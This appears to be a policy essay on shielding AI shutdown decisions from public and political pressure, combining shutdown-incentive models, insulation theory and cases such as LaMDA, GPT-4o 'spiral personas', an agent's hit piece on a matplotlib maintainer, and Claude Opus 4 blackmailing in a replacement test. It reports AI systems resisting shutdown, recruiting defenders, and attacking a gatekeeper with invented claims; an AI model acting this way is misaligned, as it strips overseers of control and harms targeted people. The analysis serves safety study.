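# Protecting AI shutdown decisions from public and political pressure

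## How outside pressure reaches a shutdown decision

The shutdown of an AI system is any decision to stop running it or to stop offering it to people. A company may suspend a system for a few days, retire it from a product while keeping a copy, withdraw it from a country, or delete it. The decision-maker is the person or body with the authority to do this, such as a chief executive, a board, a regulator or a minister. Research on shutdown has mostly concerned whether the system stops on command and whether it deceives or pressures the person who gives the command. A system can behave perfectly in both respects and still be kept running because the people who use it, build it, write about it or represent its users in a legislature do not want to lose it.

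Indirect persuasion means influencing a shutdown decision through third parties instead of by arguing with the decision-maker. Mobilization means people acting together to stop or reverse a shutdown, regardless of who or what prompted them. Insulation means rules and arrangements that reduce the consequences a decision-maker faces for an unpopular decision, such as a fixed term of office or a budget that an angry legislature cannot cut. Governments have long insulated judges and central bankers, but there is much less experience with insulating decisions about AI systems.

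### The incentive to stay on

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the shutdown problem its standard form. It considers an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goal. For almost any goal, such an agent expects more utility if it keeps operating, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown even if it has no survival instinct or fear of death. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) starts from the same observation, that an agent cannot achieve its objective once it is shut down.

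The model in *Corrigibility* has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Suppose the agent's ordinary first action is worth v if nobody presses the button, and that with this action the chance of nobody pressing is q. A manipulative action costs the agent χ in lost value but raises the chance of staying on by δ. If the programmers do press, the agent shuts down and collects a payoff c. Manipulation then has the higher expected utility whenever

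δ(v − χ − c) > qχ

The left side is the extra chance of staying on, multiplied by how much better staying on is than shutting down. The right side is the loss from manipulation in cases where nobody would have pressed the button anyway. With the invented values v = 100, q = 0.5, χ = 10 and δ = 0.2, manipulation is worthwhile for any c below 65.

One repair is to raise c until it equals the most the agent could get with the button unpressed, which removes the agent's incentive to cause or prevent the button press. If the designers set c too high, the agent gains a reason to cause its own shutdown, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm the programmers. Even with c set correctly, the repair is partial. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that an agent with this indifference may have no reason to keep the shutdown apparatus working or to make sure that people give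 it the right instruction.

The inequality doesn't specify whom the agent manipulates. Soares and colleagues had in mind an agent that deceives its programmers or physically blocks the button, and their definition of a "corrigible" system (one that cooperates with correction) rules out manipulating or deceiving programmers but doesn't mention anyone else. An appeal to users, who then complain to the company, also lowers the chance that the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues also explain why forbidding particular channels is a weak remedy. As long as the incentive remains, an agent penalized for deception has reason to find a way of influencing people that the penalty doesn't cover. Appealing to third parties is an obvious option. The norms for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), are broader. Under these norms, the model should not undermine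 the ability of its legitimate principals, the people entitled to direct it, to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. On a natural reading, that includes undermining it through public pressure.

Carey and Everitt model shutdown as a decision by a person whom the system can influence. Their running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot shapes the conversation, the person decides whether to ask it to stop, and the chatbot either obeys or does not. They call the person "vigilant" if he or she asks for shutdown whenever, on the available information, letting the system continue is worse than stopping it. Even an obedient system overseen by a vigilant person can avoid shutdown by "making itself indispensable", because the person has no reason to ask if stopping it would do real damage. Carey and Everitt therefore also require "caution",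 which the system meets only if a shutdown would leave the person, in expectation, no worse off than a neutral baseline. A popular product can fail that test without any strategy to avoid shutdown, because people have arranged their work or their evenings around it.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Under the theorems' conditions, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses early on to influence whether the button is pressed later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses. The paper does not discuss public campaigns, but winning people over fits this pattern because it takes effort now and brings nothing until somebody proposes a shutdown.

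Researchers dispute how far any of this describes real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people prefer. Staying on may help with one goal without serving the whole set, so the argument needs further premises about what the goals are and how much each weighs. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that a well-known group of theorems on shutdown avoidance tells us little about how a particular agent will behave, because they are results about most rearrangements of an agent's values.

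Thorstad also thinks the experimental evidence is weak. In the most thorough experiment he discusses, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models worked through maths problems until they received a message saying that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded) got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Thorstad is right that these results fall far short of showing a general tendency to avoid shutdown. They are even weaker evidence of indirect persuasion, since the models in the experiment had no outsiders to appeal to.

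Some designs weaken an AI's incentive to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot that takes its objective for granted has reason to disable its switch unless the human is perfectly rational, while a robot that is suitably uncertain about its objective is safer. But in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where each side has private information, telling either the human or the AI more can make the AI defer more or less often, even when both play optimally.

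All these objections leave one version of the worry unanswered, because it doesn't assume that the system has goals. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats AI systems as a population that people copy, modify and retire, and assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Applied to shutdown, this model implies that if companies retire the systems nobody misses and keep the ones whose users protest, systems with loyal defenders will accumulate, whether or not anything in their training aimed at loyalty.

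### Four routes to the decision-maker

An AI system's constituency is the people who would lose something if it were shut down and who can put pressure on whoever makes that decision. Users are usually the largest part of it. They can reduce a company's revenue by cancelling subscriptions, moving to a competitor, or warning other customers that the product may disappear. They also notice their loss on the day it happens, whereas the people a shutdown would protect often don't know that it would protect them. A regulator earns nothing from users, so they have to put pressure on it another way, typically by complaining to a legislator.

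If enough engineers refuse to carry out an order, or threaten to leave together, the decision-maker may keep the formal authority to stop a system but lose the organisation they had authority over. A mass resignation would do harm faster than subscriber cancellations, which show up in the next month's accounts, because a company with no engineers is in trouble within days. Employees also know things that outsiders do not, so their objection may be good evidence that the order is based on a mistake.

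Journalists and commentators can damage a decision-maker's reputation, and with it their standing among colleagues, investors and future employers, but they cannot dismiss anyone or cancel anything of consequence. Much of their effect is on the other groups. Users who read about people grieving for a lost chatbot learn that they are not alone, and politicians learn that there is an issue to take up.

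Politicians have the strongest means of pressure. They can dismiss an official, cut an agency's budget, hold hearings, or amend the law to remove the power to order a shutdown. They can also press a private company through licences, contracts and the threat of investigation. The decision-maker risks losing office or legal authority, and without that authority cannot order the shutdown of later systems either.

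People who want to influence a shutdown decision can use AI systems to write their messages. In *AI and Political Lobbying* (Schneier on Security, January 2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders predicted that chatbots would draft comments to regulators and letters to local newspapers, and that a system able to map political networks could identify the legislator with the most leverage over a given question. They noted that, years before ChatGPT, the US Federal Communications Commission was believed to have received at least a million automatically drafted comments on net neutrality (equal treatment of internet traffic). They saw a limit to AI's role because lobbying also depends on money and insiders, and humans would have to provide the money for the foreseeable future.

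### Where the pressure comes from

The same thousand letters opposing a shutdown could arise in any of three ways. The AI system causes the pressure when its own conduct starts the campaign, for example by telling users that it faces retirement and asking them to write to the company. It shapes the pressure when people object for their own reasons but its behaviour affects how many object, how strongly, or in what words. A companion chatbot trained to keep people talking may make them far more attached to it, and may later help them write their complaints, without ever suggesting that they complain. People can also raise the pressure alone, while the system does nothing beyond its ordinary work. They may find it useful, own shares in the company, or dislike the regulator. AI systems have occasionally recruited defenders or used publicity against a gatekeeper, but in most documented cases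 people raised the pressure by themselves.

A campaign counts as shaped by the system if it would not exist at its current size had the system behaved differently. That can be hard to judge from outside, and intent is a poor guide. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) simulates a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which recommendations gradually change users' preferences and loyalty. Removing the recommender's incentive to manipulate those preferences did not guarantee safety in an unstable environment. A system can therefore change its users' preferences without any incentive to do so, and "shaped" has to include effects that no person or machine intended.

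A thousand letters prompted by a chatbot harm an official as much as a thousand that people thought of writing themselves, but the remedy depends on where the pressure came from. If an AI system sets off campaigns, its developer can retrain it or cut off its means of contacting people. If it makes users attached to it, the developer can change the product. When people act on their own, there is nothing in the system to fix, so the remedy has to come from the arrangements around the decision. Their objection is ordinary political speech, which a free society has reason to protect.

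### What insulation changes: an illustration

A small calculation makes the effect of those arrangements easier to see. The formula and all the figures in it are the author's own illustration; they come from no published model and describe no real system. Suppose a decision-maker shuts a system down if

pH > V + (1 − s)C

Here p is the probability that the system will do serious harm if it keeps running, H is the size of the harm, and V is the value people lose if it stops. C is how much a campaign hurts the decision-maker, personally or institutionally. The degree of insulation, s, runs from 0 (the decision-maker feels all of C) to 1 (none of it). Dividing by H gives the probability of harm at which the decision-maker shuts the system down.

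| Situation, with H = 100 | V | C | s | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 10 | 0 | any | 0.10 |
| Campaign, no insulation | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Campaign, strong insulation | 10 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| True loss is 25, no campaign cost | 25 | 0 | any | 0.25 |
| True loss is 25, strong insulation | 25 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.31 |

Without a campaign, the decision-maker shuts a system down once the chance of harm passes 10%. The campaign raises that threshold to 40%, although nothing about the system has changed, and every system with a risk between those two figures stays on for the decision-maker's comfort. Insulation of s = 0.8 lowers the threshold to 16%. The same formula applies when the public demands a shutdown, which makes C negative. At C = −8, a decision-maker without insulation will stop a useful system over a 2% risk, while s = 0.8 raises the threshold to 8.4%. Insulation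 therefore moves the threshold back toward 10% whether the pressure is for or against a shutdown.

Insulation, however, acts only on C, so it doesn't stop a campaign that changes the decision-maker's beliefs about p or V. Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.3, but a campaign convinces the decision-maker that it is 0.08. The system stays on, and it would stay on even with full insulation (s = 1), which only lowers the threshold to 0.10. Similarly, life tenure protects a judge from voters' anger but not from a bad expert witness.

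The other limit is that campaigns are sometimes right. Suppose the decision-maker set V at 10, but protesters correctly point out that it is 25, because people depend on the system in ways nobody at headquarters knew about. The correct threshold is then 0.25. A fully insulated decision-maker who never heard the protesters would keep using 0.10 and would shut down a system with a 20% chance of harm, losing 25 to avoid an expected harm of 20. A decision-maker with no insulation would set the threshold too high, at 0.55 if V is 25 and C is 30. The loophole that Carey and Everitt identified also applies here. If a system has made itself indispensable, V really is high, and keeping it on may be the right choice today even though it was a mistake to let it become indispensable.

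A decision-maker would like to use the information in a protest and ignore the threat. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, worked out how far this is possible. In her model, taking part in a protest takes effort, and a political leader treats the size of the turnout as evidence. Some participants are extremists who would turn out whatever they privately knew, while people who are nearly indifferent stay at home. Only the turnout of moderates is informative, so the leader subtracts the expected number of extremists and changes policy if the estimated number of active moderates passes a critical level. A decision-maker who follows this rule discounts complaints from people who would have complained regardless. But the inference depends on participation taking effort. Once software can write a thousand distinct, sincere-sounding letters in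 a minute, the number of letters is weak evidence of how many people made an effort.

Insulation has a price even when information flows freely. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, a model from 2004, compared officials who face re-election with officials who do not. The officials know which of two actions is better for the public; the public has only an opinion about it. Some officials share the public's interests and some do not, and voters cannot tell which are which. If officials care strongly about keeping office, and voters will not learn before the election whether the decision was right, the elected ones always choose the popular action. Their knowledge then goes to waste, and the public does better to decide for itself or to hand the matter to someone whom it cannot remove, depending on how much it knows. The case for the unremovable official is strongest on technical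 questions. In exchange, the public loses its means of getting rid of an official who does not share its interests. (The usual case for independent central banks is a different one and rests on a government's temptation to allow more inflation than it promised.)

AI shutdowns fit the conditions for insulation fairly well. The questions are technical, and feedback is poor and one-sided, because when a shutdown prevents a disaster, people see only the missing product. But Maskin and Tirole favour politicians over judges for very important decisions, where an official is more likely to care about the outcome than about the next election. A decision to halt a system that might cause a catastrophe is both highly technical and very important, and their model does not establish which should count for more.

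### Six features of insulation

In practice, no official has a known value of s. Legal scholars once classed US government agencies as "independent" or "executive" according to whether their heads had removal protection. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, checked the statutes for seven signs of independence and found that none of them, including removal protection, appears in every agency that people call independent. They concluded that independence is a matter of degree. The degree also depends on who is applying the pressure. In a 2011 review on the legal site Jotwell, Gillian Metzger reports Rachel Barkow's finding that the traditional protections help against one-sided pressure from a well-financed industry but often fall short. Six features account for most of the differences between arrangements, whether the decision-maker is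 a company board or a central bank.

1. Appointment and removal. Who chooses the decision-maker, for how long, and who can dismiss him or her on what grounds? For-cause protection is a legal rule that allows removal only for stated reasons and not for disagreement; the classic American wording, from 1887, is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A body of several members with staggered terms is harder to replace at one stroke than a single head.

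2. Budget. An official with a secure post and no money can do very little. Barkow puts guaranteed funding among the protections that lawyers have neglected. For a safety committee inside a company, the money comes from the very business that a shutdown would hurt.

3. The trigger for acting. Some rules oblige the decision-maker to act once a measurable condition holds, and others leave it to judgment. Discretion makes room for forbearance, a supervisor's choice not to act against a failing institution although the grounds for acting are met. A fixed trigger gives the decision-maker something to point to when the complaints arrive. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from a US think tank, suggests that unchangeable rules with an expiry date can stand in, at least partly, for protection against removal. A trigger is only as good as the measurement behind it, and pressure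 can move to the people who do the measuring.

4. Who is heard. This feature governs whether the decision-maker learns the true V, and from whom. Open comment periods favour whoever is organised. Barkow recommends that agencies have their own expertise and the ability to gather and publish information themselves, so that the industry is not the only source of facts. A duty to consult can also let pressure in by the front door: Lisa Bressman and Robert Thompson, whose work Metzger reviews alongside Barkow's, describe how consultation requirements give a US president substantial influence over agencies that he does not formally control.

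5. Override. An override is a lawful way for elected officials to reverse an insulated decision. It answers part of Maskin and Tirole's worry about officials whom nobody can remove. Much depends on what it takes. A recorded vote of the whole legislature within a deadline makes politicians own the reversal, and a telephone call from a minister's office does not.

6. Timing. Did the arrangement exist before the constituency grew, or did somebody try to build it in the middle of the fight? Both V and C tend to rise as people come to rely on a system, so the same rule is cheap to adopt early and expensive to adopt late. Barkow's structural reforms meet this difficulty in ordinary regulation. Bagley, in *Agency Hygiene*, replies to her that once an interest group has captured an agency, reshaping it in the way she proposes may be politically infeasible. He would set up a separate body within the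 executive branch to look for capture and document it, and would, most provocatively, require the executive to carry out that body's recommendations unless Congress formally objected.

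## AI systems that recruit defenders or turn publicity on a gatekeeper

Shutdown decisions need more protection from public and political pressure if AI systems can start campaigns themselves. Three incidents are relevant: an engineer's defence of a Google chatbot in 2022, a wave of chatbot personas with human promoters in 2025, and a software agent's public attack on a volunteer in 2026. Experiments on persuasion provide much firmer evidence than any of these incidents, but on a narrower question.

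### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Google put engineer Blake Lemoine on paid leave. He had become convinced that LaMDA, a chatbot Google was testing internally, was sentient. Before he lost access to his account, he emailed a 200-person Google mailing list under the subject line "LaMDA is sentient" and asked his colleagues to take care of it while he was away. Nobody answered, according to the Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *The Google Engineer Who Thinks the Company's AI Has Come to Life*. He had also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoken to a representative of the US House Judiciary Committee before he went to the press. Kahn (2022) reports in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient' is ridiculous* that Google said it put him on leave because he had leaked confidential information and taken a series of provocative actions,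 including the search for a lawyer.

Lemoine denied hiring the lawyer. In Lodewick (2022), *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, he says that LaMDA asked for a lawyer, that he invited an attorney to his house, and that LaMDA decided to retain the attorney after a conversation. If his account is accurate, the chatbot's output led a human to bring in a lawyer, which would make this an early case of pressure caused by an AI system.

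Lemoine is the only source for it, however, and the transcript he published gives reason for caution. Near the start of *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine tells the chatbot he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA agrees enthusiastically. A model that has learned to continue conversations plausibly will tend to go along with a question like that, so the answer is weak evidence of what it would have raised unprompted. The transcript also marks the question as edited. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the chatbot also discussed its rights with Google researchers and expressed a fear of being turned off.

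The campaign failed. Lemoine said that the lawyer backed off because major firms had threatened him and he worried about being disbarred. He also said that Google had sent a cease-and-desist letter, which Google denied. By the end of July the company had fired him, as Prater (2022) reports in *Google's AI chatbot—sentient and similar to 'a kid that happened to know physics'*. Google was in a comfortable position throughout because AI researchers overwhelmingly rejected the claim, the one dissenting employee was bound by confidentiality rules, and LaMDA had no public users who would have missed it. The dispute was also about whether LaMDA was a person, not about a planned shutdown. The case shows that a chatbot can win over one well-placed employee, who will then try the press, the law and Congress in quick succession, but not that such an employee can persuade anyone else.

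### The spiral personas of 2025

Three years later, many more people had access to chatbots, and some began promoting them. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users who publicised chatbot personas on Reddit and elsewhere. These personas are characters that a language model keeps up across many conversations. Lopez calls them spiral personas because their writing constantly returns to spirals and recursion.

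She read hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand, plus a few other websites, and avoided AI assistance in case the systems interfered with the research. In replies to readers, she said she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Even the upper end is less than one in a thousand of the 190 million daily users she assumes for ChatGPT. She could only find people who posted in public, and she had very few complete conversations, so her post is better evidence of what these accounts did than of why they did it.

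Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025, a few over the following months and a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then handled most ChatGPT conversations. She suspects an update on 27 March caused the rise. Many people blamed a release on 28 April that was notorious for flattering users, but it came after the rise. Users credited a change on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, which also looks slightly too late.

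By May, people were returning to dormant Reddit accounts to introduce their personas, typically with a short preamble of their own and then a long manifesto in which the persona announced its awakening. In June the pairs took on projects. They set up forums and websites, circulated prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and campaigned for AI rights with fairly consistent demands. Around midsummer some accounts were posting almost nothing that a human had written. The activity then cooled in August, and Lopez's explanation is that OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August, a decision that users immediately campaigned to reverse. (She warns that individual cases did not all follow this order.)

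The AI-rights advocacy is the part most relevant to shutdown. Lopez was most comfortable with it because she considered it mostly honest and the legitimate way for an unhappy group to improve its situation. The personas also often described the end of a chat as something close to death. A user who believes this has a reason to oppose retiring a model long before any company proposes it.

One commenter on the post objected to the word "parasitic". If the users believed they were talking to sentient beings in trouble, the commenter argued, then posting on their behalf was humanitarian aid, perhaps misguided, and no more mysterious than other altruism. The commenter compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a text that infects its hosts and makes them build large halls in which to read it aloud, which leaves out that Christians spread the text because they believe it. Lopez replied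 that a host's good intentions don't settle whether the relationship is parasitic, since an ant with a fungal infection might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. She also doubted that altruism was the whole motive. She thought the chatbots had given users an inflated sense of their own importance as early members of a new era.

The commenter and Lopez can both be right, because the commenter explains why someone who holds the belief acts on it, while Lopez asks where the belief came from. Her best evidence that the model contributed is that people with very different interests posted about the same themes, and that some were upset to find their private insights on other people's pages. But people also copied from one another, and in the few transcripts she found, the user had often begun with a prompt designed to produce such a persona. The evidence fits better with the model shaping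 the pressure than causing it. Without GPT-4o's tendencies there would have been far fewer manifestos, but users wanted the personas, went looking for them and did the posting.

Lopez warns that future models will know from the GPT-4o episode that a public campaign can work. She also considers the possibility that models were working out political strategies against their own retirement, but thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without malicious intent. Nothing in her material requires the models to have planned anything. If personas that inspire their users to post get copied more than personas that don't, they will become common, just as chain letters that ask for copies outnumber those that don't.

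### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The clearest case of an AI system using publicity against someone who had refused it something involves matplotlib, a plotting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of its volunteer maintainers, who decide which proposed changes enter the software. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to stand behind any new code, because AI-generated submissions were taking up so much of the volunteers' time. In February 2026 a small performance improvement was proposed by MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on a computer with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent answered with a link to an article it had written about him (Willison, 2026).

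The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI contributors and attributed his decision to insecurity and a wish to protect his territory. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent went through his past contributions to build a charge of hypocrisy, searched for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. A second article followed, and then an apology. Shambaugh calls the episode an influence operation against a "supply chain gatekeeper", a person who must approve code before it reaches the people who run it.

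The decision stood, and it would have stood on the merits too, because the maintainers had set the task aside for beginners to learn on and later concluded that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. But Shambaugh estimates, from his own impression of comments about himself, that about a quarter of those he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had read its article but not his account or the full discussion. Ars Technica also published quotations attributed to him that he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

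The agent's operator eventually wrote to Shambaugh anonymously and described how much they had directed it. Nobody has verified this account. The operator claimed to have set the agent up as a kind of social experiment, and to have told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog frequently about its work. The operator said that when the agent reported other people's comments, the usual reply was to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have said afterwards only that the agent should act more professionally. The agent nevertheless kept running for six days after the article appeared.

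The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a scientific programming god and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to back down if it was right, and not to be an asshole. The file contained nothing about attacking people and none of the elaborate tricks people usually use to get around a model's safeguards. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator could not say when two of the more combative lines were added.

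Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent was active continuously for 59 hours and produced long, widely researched articles faster than a person could have, which supports the first explanation. So does the apology, which doesn't look like the work of a troll. The reasons for doubt are that the operator is anonymous, had every reason to play down their own part, and supplied no activity logs. The odds seem reasonable, but even in the most likely case, a human gave the agent a blog, a combative character and a standing instruction not to ask first.

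On that version, the system did cause the pressure, although no shutdown was at stake when it wrote the article. Shambaugh was well placed to resist. His project had adopted its rule before the dispute, his fellow maintainers agreed with it, and no angry reader could dismiss him or cut his pay. He could also reply at length to a large audience. He thinks the same attack would work today against the right person. That person might be an official in the middle of a contested appointment or someone with a real secret. After this attack, Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account went quiet. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported another case of an agent putting pressure on a software maintainer.

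### What persuasion experiments measure

The incidents don't show how good AI systems are at changing people's minds when they try. The best measurements come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They preregistered four experiments and collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either an AI model or a human, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

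The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and were paid to research them. The table shows how much each group raised average agreement compared with the control group, and how much more AI raised it.

| Human persuaders | Rise over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
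|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They became slightly more persuasive, but the improvement was not statistically significant. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human typing speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell which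 claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children, and had either human canvassers or an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, try to persuade them to donate. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

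This is strong evidence that a current AI model can persuade strangers to do things by text, but much weaker evidence that a model could recruit people to defend it. The researchers chose the cause and instructed the models to argue for it, so the results don't show whether a model would start such a conversation itself. Participants also didn't have to do anything lasting. Giving away part of a £1 bonus takes far less commitment than writing to a legislator every week or resigning. Earlier work by several of the same researchers is more relevant because AI persuaded people to sign petitions, but it also found that fact-heavy conversations, which are very effective at changing opinions, are less effective at producing political action. And the participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger. A companion chatbot that has spoken to someone every evening for a year might be much more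 persuasive, or the user might see through it, but these experiments didn't test that.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers ran a follow-up that they had not registered in advance. Among participants from the first three experiments who responded, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

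How reassuring that is depends on how long the decision takes. Opposition would have to be renewed repeatedly to last through months of hearings, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain an effect. But a company may reverse a product suspension within a week, and opinions would only have to last that long to influence the decision.

Letters from people an AI has persuaded to write are also harder to discount than letters written by software. Real people have made the effort to write them, and many may be the moderates whose turnout counts as evidence in Lohmann's model of protest. To discount these letters, the decision-maker would have to find out what the writers had heard and from whom.

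### Models facing replacement in developers' tests

Developers have tested how models respond to learning that they will be replaced, usually in invented workplaces. The best-known result is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails indicating that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

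Those pleas are direct persuasion, because they go to the decision-maker. The same system card reports that Claude Opus 4 also contacted outsiders, in a test unrelated to replacement. When it discovered serious wrongdoing by its users, had the means to act on a computer and had instructions to take initiative, it sometimes sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. So the model could use the press to try to stop something, and it could object to its own replacement, but neither test examined whether it would use the press to prevent its replacement. Anthropic has replaced Claude Opus 4 several times since, and the figures describe that model in contrived situations. They are useful mainly for showing that a test of this behaviour should include outsiders the model can contact and a shutdown it might want to prevent.

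### Developers' written rules on resisting shutdown

Developers now write down how their models should behave when people want to stop them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude disagree but limits how. Claude may raise concerns in the conversation, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It may also report a concern through a channel set up by someone with the authority to do so. Claude may not deceive, sabotage, secretly hold back effort, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown and retraining. The constitution also rules out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, which would cover most approaches to a journalist.

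OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, addresses the problem by limiting the goals a model can have. Under the late 2025 version, a model may pursue only objectives that follow from its instructions and the Spec itself, and may not adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as a goal of its own.

Rules about goals and rules about conduct treat indirect persuasion differently. A rule about goals does not cover a companion chatbot that has no aim of surviving but makes its users devoted to it because of how it learned to talk. Anthropic's rule concerns conduct, so it applies whatever the model's motives are, but it has to separate acceptable from unacceptable answers within ordinary conversation. Suppose a user learns that a model is about to be retired and asks it how to complain. Explaining how to write to the company is a normal service, and refusing would hinder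 legitimate speech. Volunteering the idea, or describing the retirement as a death, is closer to resistance. Some answers fall in between because they are accurate but still make the user angrier.

Neither the Claude Opus 4 tests nor the persuasion experiments measure whether models keep to these rules when they talk to a sympathetic user. This would not be difficult to test. Researchers could tell a model, partway through a long and friendly conversation, that its developer is going to retire it. They could count how often it suggests a protest and how often it does so only after the user asks, and compare its tone with that of a conversation about the retirement of another product. They could then follow the users for a few weeks to see who wrote to the company.

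Good test results would still cover only the models a developer controls, in roughly the conditions it tested. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh points out that OpenClaw agents run on personal computers, using a mixture of commercial and freely available models, and that nobody has central control to turn them all off. Each agent reads a personality file every time it starts, written by whoever set it up and sometimes by the agent itself.

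## The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. Users got it back within days in August 2025 but not in February 2026, although the later protest was larger, at least on X. The model and the decision-maker were the same both times, and no published rule protected OpenAI's management from customer pressure. The comparison therefore shows what can make a shutdown last without such protection. Both times, GPT-4o was retired only from ChatGPT, and developers could still use it through OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software calls a model.

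### August 2025: withdrawn and restored

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users the same day, without warning, and had it write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some users had lost a working routine or suspected that OpenAI was now sending their questions to cheaper models, while others missed a companion. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

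By Sunday 10 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He also raised some usage limits and wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that only paying users got the model back, and that OpenAI would decide when to retire it by watching how many of them used it.

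### February 2026: retired for good

Relations between OpenAI and GPT-4o's users got worse over the autumn. In late September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the service could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI called this a safety measure, and users started a petition against it. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and added "I hope it dies soon", as Wu records, but later deleted the post. Families had begun suing OpenAI in August. In November plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits together, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site.

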